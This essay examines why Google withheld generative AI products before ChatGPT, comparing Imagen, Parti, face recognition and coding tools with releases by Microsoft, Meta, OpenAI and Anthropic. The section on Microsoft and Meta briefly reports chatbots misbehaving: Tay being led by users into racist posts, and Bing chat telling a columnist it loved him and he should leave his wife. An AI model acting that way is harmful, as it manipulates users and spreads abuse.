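In May and June 2022, Google researchers described Imagen and Parti, which generate pictures from written descriptions, and said they would not release either model. Requests for such pictures take few customers from advertisers, so fear for search revenue can hardly explain the decision. Poor quality cannot explain it either. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that people clearly preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that some outsiders could already use.

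Saharia and colleagues gave specific reasons for withholding Imagen. People could use it for harassment and misinformation. Nearly half of its roughly 860 million training examples came from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

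In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave similar reasons for holding back Parti, which sometimes produced sexual images after training on LAION. They avoided people even in their own examples, using animals as the main characters. Their planned next steps included filters for requests and finished pictures.

Some of these concerns go beyond Google's reputation. Yu and colleagues pointed out that a hidden watermark could help expose disinformation but would not protect a person whose likeness someone had used without consent. Google also put visible watermarks on the pictures so that people could always recognize them, according to its *How AI creates photorealistic images from text*. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to make every offensive picture traceable to it.

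The evidence for the reasons was weaker than the list suggests. Saharia and colleagues called their bias tests preliminary and left a full analysis to later work. Researchers wrote the papers, so the reasons may not be the ones that persuaded executives. But both teams thanked Jeff Dean and Zoubin Ghahramani for feedback or guidance, so two of the leaders who later defended Google's caution about chatbots knew the projects.

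Google responded to competition faster when the rival threatened Search. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September 2022, a month after Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, but Google did not declare a code red after either release. It added an image generator to Bard only in February 2024, about sixteen months after DALL-E 2 opened, whereas it had released Bard itself less than four months after ChatGPT. If Google had been waiting only for the public to get used to a rival's mistakes, it should have moved quickly on image generators too.

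That difference helps explain why Google stopped holding back its chatbots, but not why it held them back in the first place. The image generators show that Google would hold back a generative model over safety and reputation concerns even when little advertising revenue was at stake.

### Face recognition

Google's refusal to sell general face recognition was also public from the start. In a December 2018 post about using AI to detect eye disease, Google said it would not offer such a service before working through "important technology and policy questions", and noted that some other companies had chosen differently. Google gave up sales by refusing, but it also used the refusal to advertise its restraint.

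The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the decision in its *Comment on Google's Commitment Not to Sell a Facial Recognition Surveillance Product*. The ACLU credited the employees who had campaigned for the AI Principles, and noted that Amazon had just told New York's city council that it supplied its face recognition product to government agencies. Because employees and campaigners were watching, refusing on principle was also good for Google's reputation.

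Google's later conduct looks less like publicity. According to Bryson's *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019), Google asked an outside advisory council to test its proposed policy on face recognition and planned to spend a whole day of the council's limited time on it. Google dissolved the council before it met, after employees objected to one of the members. It then paid BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to assess its tool for recognizing celebrities. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) says BSR kept editorial control and Google built BSR's recommendations into the design. The face recognition policy also became a precedent for other decisions, according to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*.

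IBM also turned down such work. Early in the pandemic, its ethics board rejected a client's request for face recognition that would spot fevers and masks, because manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, Reuters reported. IBM left the face recognition business six months later.

For face recognition, Google stated a condition for changing its mind, sought outside criticism and offered a narrower product in the meantime. Google likewise offered LaMDA in a narrower product, AI Test Kitchen. But it never publicly said what LaMDA would have to achieve before a wider release, and no outside assessment of LaMDA comparable to BSR's is known.

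### Google's coding tools and GitHub Copilot

The best test for inertia would be a harmless product, and a coding assistant comes close. It is unlikely to offend anyone, and many of its mistakes show up when the code fails to run. It does replace some searches, and GitHub (2021) promoted its assistant, Copilot, partly as a way to avoid having to "tediously tailor a search" for answers online. But a programmer looking up a command is rarely shopping, so Google had little advertising revenue to lose.

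Copilot still reached the market first. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had built it with OpenAI over about a year. On 29 June 2021, GitHub gave access to a small group of outside testers, when hundreds of developers inside the company were already using it every day (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). A year later it put Copilot on general sale for $10 a month (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month*, 2022).

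Google had started at about the same time. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) described a tool that came out of a two-year collaboration between Google's engineering and research groups. A Transformer suggested how to finish a line of code, and older rule-based software checked the suggestion, for example by confirming that the function it used existed. In the programming language Go, about 8 percent of suggestions would not have compiled, and the check removed four-fifths of those.

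More than 10,000 Google engineers used an internal code-completion tool over three months, and they spent 6 percent less time between builds and tests than a control group. Maxim Tabachnyk and Stoyan Nikolov of Google, who reported the results, named GitHub's Copilot as a useful product that already existed, but they offered their own tool only to colleagues.

Alphabet had a second project, called Pitchfork, at its experimental laboratory, X. It aimed to teach code "to write and rewrite itself", according to a Business Insider investigation quoted in beSpacific's *Google has a secret new project*. The project moved to Google Labs in the summer of 2022, a sign that leaders considered it more important. X says that the team had by then spent four years on prototypes. The team launched several coding products at Google's conference in May 2023, including Duet AI. The version for developers went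 on general sale that December (Calder, 2023, *Announcing General Availability of Duet AI for Developers*).

Google publicly launched its coding assistant almost two years after Copilot's first outside test, and put it on general sale almost eighteen months after Copilot. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud launches coding AI assistant with Duet AI for Developers* (2023) called the December release Google's first push into a market where GitHub and Amazon already competed.

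Misjudged demand explains the early part of this delay fairly well. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, recalled that in 2019 most software engineers, at Google or anywhere else, would not have imagined how machine learning could help with their work. The first results were also modest, with Google's tool writing about 3 percent of new code in July 2022. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, put the share at 28.7 percent by March 2025, using a slightly different calculation. An executive looking at the 2022 figure might reasonably have seen a helpful feature rather than a business.

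Inertia explains the later part better. If Google had only underestimated demand, it should have corrected the mistake when Copilot appeared in 2021, or at the latest when GitHub began charging for it. Google's engineers plainly knew about Copilot. Yet two groups in different parts of Alphabet were working on similar problems, and neither sold a product until after the code red. The internal tool was already making Google's engineers more productive, so its developers could succeed without launching it outside the company.

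Google had also trained its internal tool on private code, so it could not simply release the same model to customers. Training a model on other people's public code would have raised copyright questions, and in November 2022 programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. These practical obstacles could explain some of the delay, although GitHub and OpenAI had decided to accept the copyright risk.

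The small model may also be why Google missed the signal from coding that Pichai mentioned on Cheeky Pint. Google's engineers were using a model with about 0.5 billion parameters, chosen partly for its speed and low cost, so their daily work would not have shown them how much the larger models were improving.

No public record shows anyone at Google objecting to a coding assistant on grounds of safety, law or advertising, whereas people did refuse to release the chatbot Meena. But the coding tools suggest that Google would have been slow to sell a language-model product even if nobody had been afraid of it.

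### Microsoft and Meta

If the memory of Tay made Google cautious, it should have affected Microsoft at least as much. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot in 2016, less than a day after its release, when users got it to call for a race war and suggest that Hitler was right, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It set up an ethics committee the following year. One of its panels later spent more than two years debating software that imitates a person's voice, and allowed a full release in February 2021 only with restrictions, such as proof that the speaker had agreed, Reuters reported.

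But Microsoft took a much larger risk once it saw an opportunity in search. On 7 February 2023 it began letting people on a waitlist use a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, but did not withdraw the product. So a company that had already been humiliated by one chatbot could tolerate another failure when the possible gain was large enough.

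Microsoft had much less advertising revenue to protect than Google. Search and news advertising brought in about 6 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2022, while search alone brought in more than half of Alphabet's. A week before the Bing launch, the analyst Dexter Thillien said ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to seriously threaten Google's search business (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft went ahead despite those faults. Its greater readiness to disrupt a market in which it had a small share is consistent with Arrow's replacement effect.

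Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, while Google opened Bard as a separate product six weeks later and was slower to put generated answers in Search. This suggests that Google was protecting its results page or its reputation for accuracy. It is weaker evidence about Google's motives before ChatGPT, because Microsoft had not put such a chatbot in Bing then either, even though it had little search revenue to lose.

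Meta is the better comparison for those years because it was also a huge company with a reputation to worry about. In August 2022, the month Google opened AI Test Kitchen, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Americans could talk to about a wide range of subjects. When it made racist remarks, Meta defended it and left it online. Google would not do this before ChatGPT. One difference between the companies was that Meta sold advertising on social networks and had no web search engine.

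Advertising may not have made the difference. People don't visit Facebook to check facts, so a false answer from Meta did less damage to the trust its business relied on than one from Google would have. Meta's staff also worried about bad publicity, yet the company released a public chatbot. Before launching a product or publishing research, staff had to answer questions about its risks, including how people might misinterpret it, according to the Inquirer.

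The reception of BlenderBot 3 also makes Google's missed opportunity look smaller. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the chatbot was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it would change the subject if a user asked about religion. LeCun was defending a product that ChatGPT had just outshone, but Google would probably have put similar limits on a public LaMDA, which might then have attracted as little interest.

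Meta's next release, Galactica, went worse. Meta released this model for working with scientific knowledge in November 2022 and took it down after three days because critics had found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later and became very popular even though it also made things up. The difference in reception supports Dean's view that a large company had more to fear from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. But the products also served different purposes, since scientists expected Galactica to be accurate and many people used ChatGPT for writing and play.

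### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had no search engine and hardly any products when it held back GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but kept the largest version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Still, OpenAI gave a reason for holding the model back and then released it in stages. Meena's developers proposed something similar, but Google's leaders turned them down.

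OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tested it for risks. The public got some access sooner through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was already running on an early version. OpenAI had no search revenue at stake and badly wanted to sell the model, yet it still took about seven months, so a delay of that length needs no special explanation. But Google had LaMDA for at least eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, and Meena was almost three years old by then.

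OpenAI was not always careful, though. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, it rushed to release ChatGPT while it was still testing GPT-4 because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had begun offering Claude once the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed.

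That is the principled reversal described earlier, in which a release adds little harm because a rival has already released a product. Like most of Google's explanations, this one dates from after ChatGPT, when restraint had become something to boast about. Anthropic was also a young company with few staff to run a consumer product. But it held back a chatbot in 2022 without having a search business or a famous brand to protect, so something other than advertising could explain why Google waited that year.

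### What a documented refusal looks like

In October 2020, Google Cloud refused to build a credit-scoring system because of possible harm, and its decision shows the kind of evidence such a refusal can leave. It is a fair standard for the chatbots because Google made the Meena decision in the same year.

| Part of the record | Credit scoring at Google Cloud, 2020 | Imagen, 2022 | Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022 |
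|---|---|---|---|
| A definite proposal | A client's request | No launch plan made public | A limited release of Meena; LaMDA in Assistant |
| Evidence of harm | The bias in past lending data | An audit of the training data and small bias tests | No safety score for Meena; detailed scores for LaMDA |
| A standard for release | Research must first deal with the bias | None stated | The AI Principles, with no pass mark |
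| Who answered for the decision | A committee of about 20, by unanimous vote | The researchers, in their paper | Unnamed leaders |
| Reasons given at the time | Yes, in a policy sent to staff | Yes, in detail | Yes for Meena, in general terms |

The public record on the chatbots contains real safety concerns and, for LaMDA, measurements, but no named person or body that compared those measurements with a standard and said no. Google was able to make decisions that way. It may have done so for LaMDA and kept the record private, since the credit-scoring vote became public only because Google officials described it to Reuters. Otherwise, leaders may have turned down requests informally or never reached a decision.

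### The cases against the predictions

| Case | What the company did | Reason given at the time | Search business | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen and Parti, 2022 | Google published papers and held back the models | Misuse, biased data, sexual images | Large, but hardly threatened | Principled and reputational caution |
| Face recognition, from 2018 | Google refused a general service and sold a narrow one | Unresolved technical and policy questions | Large, but not threatened | Principled and reputational caution |
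| Coding tools, 2020 to 2023 | Google used them internally and sold none until 2023 | None | Large, but hardly threatened | Misjudged demand, then inertia |
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft released it and withdrew it within a day | Abusive posts | Small | Too little caution |
| Bing chat, 2023 | Microsoft released it and then limited its conversations | Long conversations confused the chatbot | Small | Little advertising to lose |
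| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Meta released it with strict limits | Safety, for the limits | None | Caution without fear for search |
| Galactica, 2022 | Meta released it and withdrew it after three days | Criticism of false and biased text | None | Reputational caution |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI released it in stages | Misleading news, impersonation, spam | None | Principled caution, perhaps with a wish for publicity |
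| GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | OpenAI tested it for months before release | Safety testing | None | Principled and reputational caution |
| Claude, 2022 | Anthropic kept it for research | Not speeding up AI progress, stated in 2023 | None | Principled caution, or few resources |

Companies with no search advertising also often held back releases, which counts against the view that Google must have been protecting its search advertising. Google was slow with coding tools too, which counts against the view that it was slow only where it saw danger. Bing chat and BlenderBot 3 are the best evidence for the advertising explanation, because Microsoft and Meta had less search revenue to lose and were more willing to let the public talk to a chatbot.

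Ten cases cannot settle the matter, and they are not a fair sample. People remember spectacular failures such as Tay and well-publicized refusals such as GPT-2, while a product that stalled inside Microsoft or Meta may have left no public trace. Every pair of companies also differs in more than one respect. Besides lacking a search engine, Meta had a different reputation and a different kind of user from Google. OpenAI had no advertising revenue, but it was also small and needed to attract attention.

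The companies also based their decisions partly on what the others were doing. Before ChatGPT, AI companies seemed to share a policy of caution about releasing new models, according to the LessWrong review. As long as they all kept to it, no company lost much by waiting. The review quotes Mallaby's view that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Google may therefore have held back before November 2022 partly because its rivals were doing the same.
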